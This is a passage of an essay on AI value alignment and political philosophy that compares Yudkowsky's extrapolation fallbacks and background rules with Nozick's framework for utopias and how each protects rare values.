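The filter might even remove rare values. In the running example, people care only about their favoured use, so any of them would put the whole stock into it if they could. Taken literally, the filter would exclude all hundred people's preferences. Most real people care somewhat about others and would keep most of their influence. But a would-be sculptor who would take every star without asking would lose that part of her value, while one who would ask first might keep it.

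In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested other fallbacks, and thought designers should have about three tries in all. One fallback was to extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. That would erase rare values completely, because a generic human has nobody's idiosyncrasies. Another was to extrapolate an imaginary civilisation of varied and exceptionally nice people. Its people would have rare values, but not those of anyone alive.

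### A few common rules, with freedom inside them

The choice between a collective and an individual rule is less stark if each governs different questions. A few common rules could apply to everyone, and within them people could use their own domains or shares as they liked.

Yudkowsky's hope for a few background rules that work like laws of nature is one version. People already live under background rules such as ageing, which he would gladly abolish. His *Free to Optimize* (2009) explains why he prefers rules of this kind to an AI that manages each life. Suppose an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 and gives you $250 because it wants you to have a million. If it would have made up any shortfall, your work made no difference to the total. Gravity, by contrast, doesn't adjust to individuals, and people can learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly.

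Rules that don't refer to individuals can't single out someone with an unusual taste, but for the same reason they offer no special help to the woman who needs a superintelligence to reconstruct a dead language. They may also be hard to keep simple. One commenter on the essay doubts that the improvements people want could be as simple as physical laws, and suspects that applying them would require something like a mind. For example, a rule against torture works only if something can recognise torture.

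Nozick's version is a "framework for utopias", in which people form whatever communities they like but can't force anyone to join. The communities needn't be liberal. One might restrict which books circulate, and a communist community could refuse to let members opt out of sharing. Nozick also thinks people can discover good communities better by trying out many than by designing a perfect society in advance. Since people keep records, they can revive a way of life that earlier generations abandoned, which gives rare values a second chance they wouldn't get under a single design for everyone.

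The two proposals differ most over who may change the common rules. Yudkowsky leaves his background rules out of the first design because they are guesses and would be hard to remove. Humankind would have to choose them through its extrapolated wishes. Nozick leaves many details open, but he would permanently fix the principle that membership is voluntary, which is the kind of one-way step Yudkowsky wants to avoid. Nozick would even let a person sell himself into slavery, though nobody could make that choice for him.

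In both designs, the inner layer protects self-regarding values however few people hold them, but the outer layer can reduce that protection. Suppose each of the hundred people owns a hundredth of the stock, but the common rules impose a levy of a tenth on every share. If averaging determines how the levy is spent, it goes to A, and C's share falls from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If the levy goes to the hybrid, the utility of C's supporter rises from 0.01 to 0.089, while that of A's supporters falls from 0.9 to 0.89.

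The size of the levy also depends on the outer rule. Under averaging, the levy would go to A and rise to 100 per cent, which would abolish the shares. Under unanimity there would be no levy, because C's supporter would veto spending it on A and A's supporters would veto spending it on the hybrid.

Even a limited common layer needs resources. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that taxes to support Nozick's minimal state might destroy communities that produce little surplus. Someone also has to decide what belongs to whom. Bader notes that the argument for the framework gives no clear account of property, so the disputes over equal shares also arise in a layered design.

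The right to leave also makes it harder to preserve rare values that take a group to practice. If the woman who loves the dead language finds fifty people willing to speak it, their village may end as soon as one of them leaves. Nozick would let members bind themselves by contract. Bader points out that this conflicts with the aim of letting everyone live in the community they like best, because a member who changes her mind would be stuck in a community she no longer wants. But letting her leave could end the community for everyone else.

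### Where the common rules stop

Bader argues that a framework of this kind can promise to satisfy only people's preferences about their own communities. Preferences about other people's communities, or about the framework itself, can conflict in ways that no arrangement can satisfy. A layered design therefore often satisfies a world-directed value only within the holder's own community. The campaigner against green shoes can found a town where nobody wears them, but she can't stop people elsewhere from wearing them. People who believe that nobody should live beyond a natural span can grow old and die among friends who agree with them, while everyone else lives on.

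Nozick distinguishes three attitudes that such people might take. Existential utopians only want their kind of community to exist, so the framework suits them perfectly. Missionary utopians want everyone to join but insist that they do so freely. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone to join. If the campaigner is a missionary, the framework protects her right to spend centuries trying to persuade the wearers. If she is an imperialist, she gets her town but stays dissatisfied. Nozick gives the same answer to people who want all of humanity united in one task. They may unite with anyone who is willing, but they can't conscript the rest.

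Whether other world-directed values are satisfied depends on whom the common rules protect. As under ELYSIUM, the opponent of animal suffering gets what she wants everywhere only if those rules cover animals. The choice of whom to protect also determines what happens to artificial people. Someone with such a value may therefore gain more from one clause in the common rules than from a very large share of resources.

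This gives people a strong reason to describe their own wishes as matters for the common rules. Nozick thinks that merely knowing about distant nonconformists doesn't harm anyone, but he is less sure about a village street, where people can't easily avoid what offends them. He asks whether the majority may ban nudity there and, if so, whether it could also require everyone to wear a badge proving that they had given to the needy, on the grounds that people without badges are offensive to look at. He admits that he sees no clear answer. The campaigner could make the same argument about green shoes, and whether she succeeded would depend on what counted as harm under the common rules.

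The rules also have to protect people who disagree with them. Bader notes that if the only aim is for everyone to live in the community they like best, killing or brainwashing the dissatisfied would achieve that aim. In the running example, A's supporters could forcibly convert C's supporter and then truthfully report that nobody objected. A ban on forced conversion would prevent this, but it has to be in place before they try, because once C's supporter is content with A, nobody would have a reason to ask for the ban.
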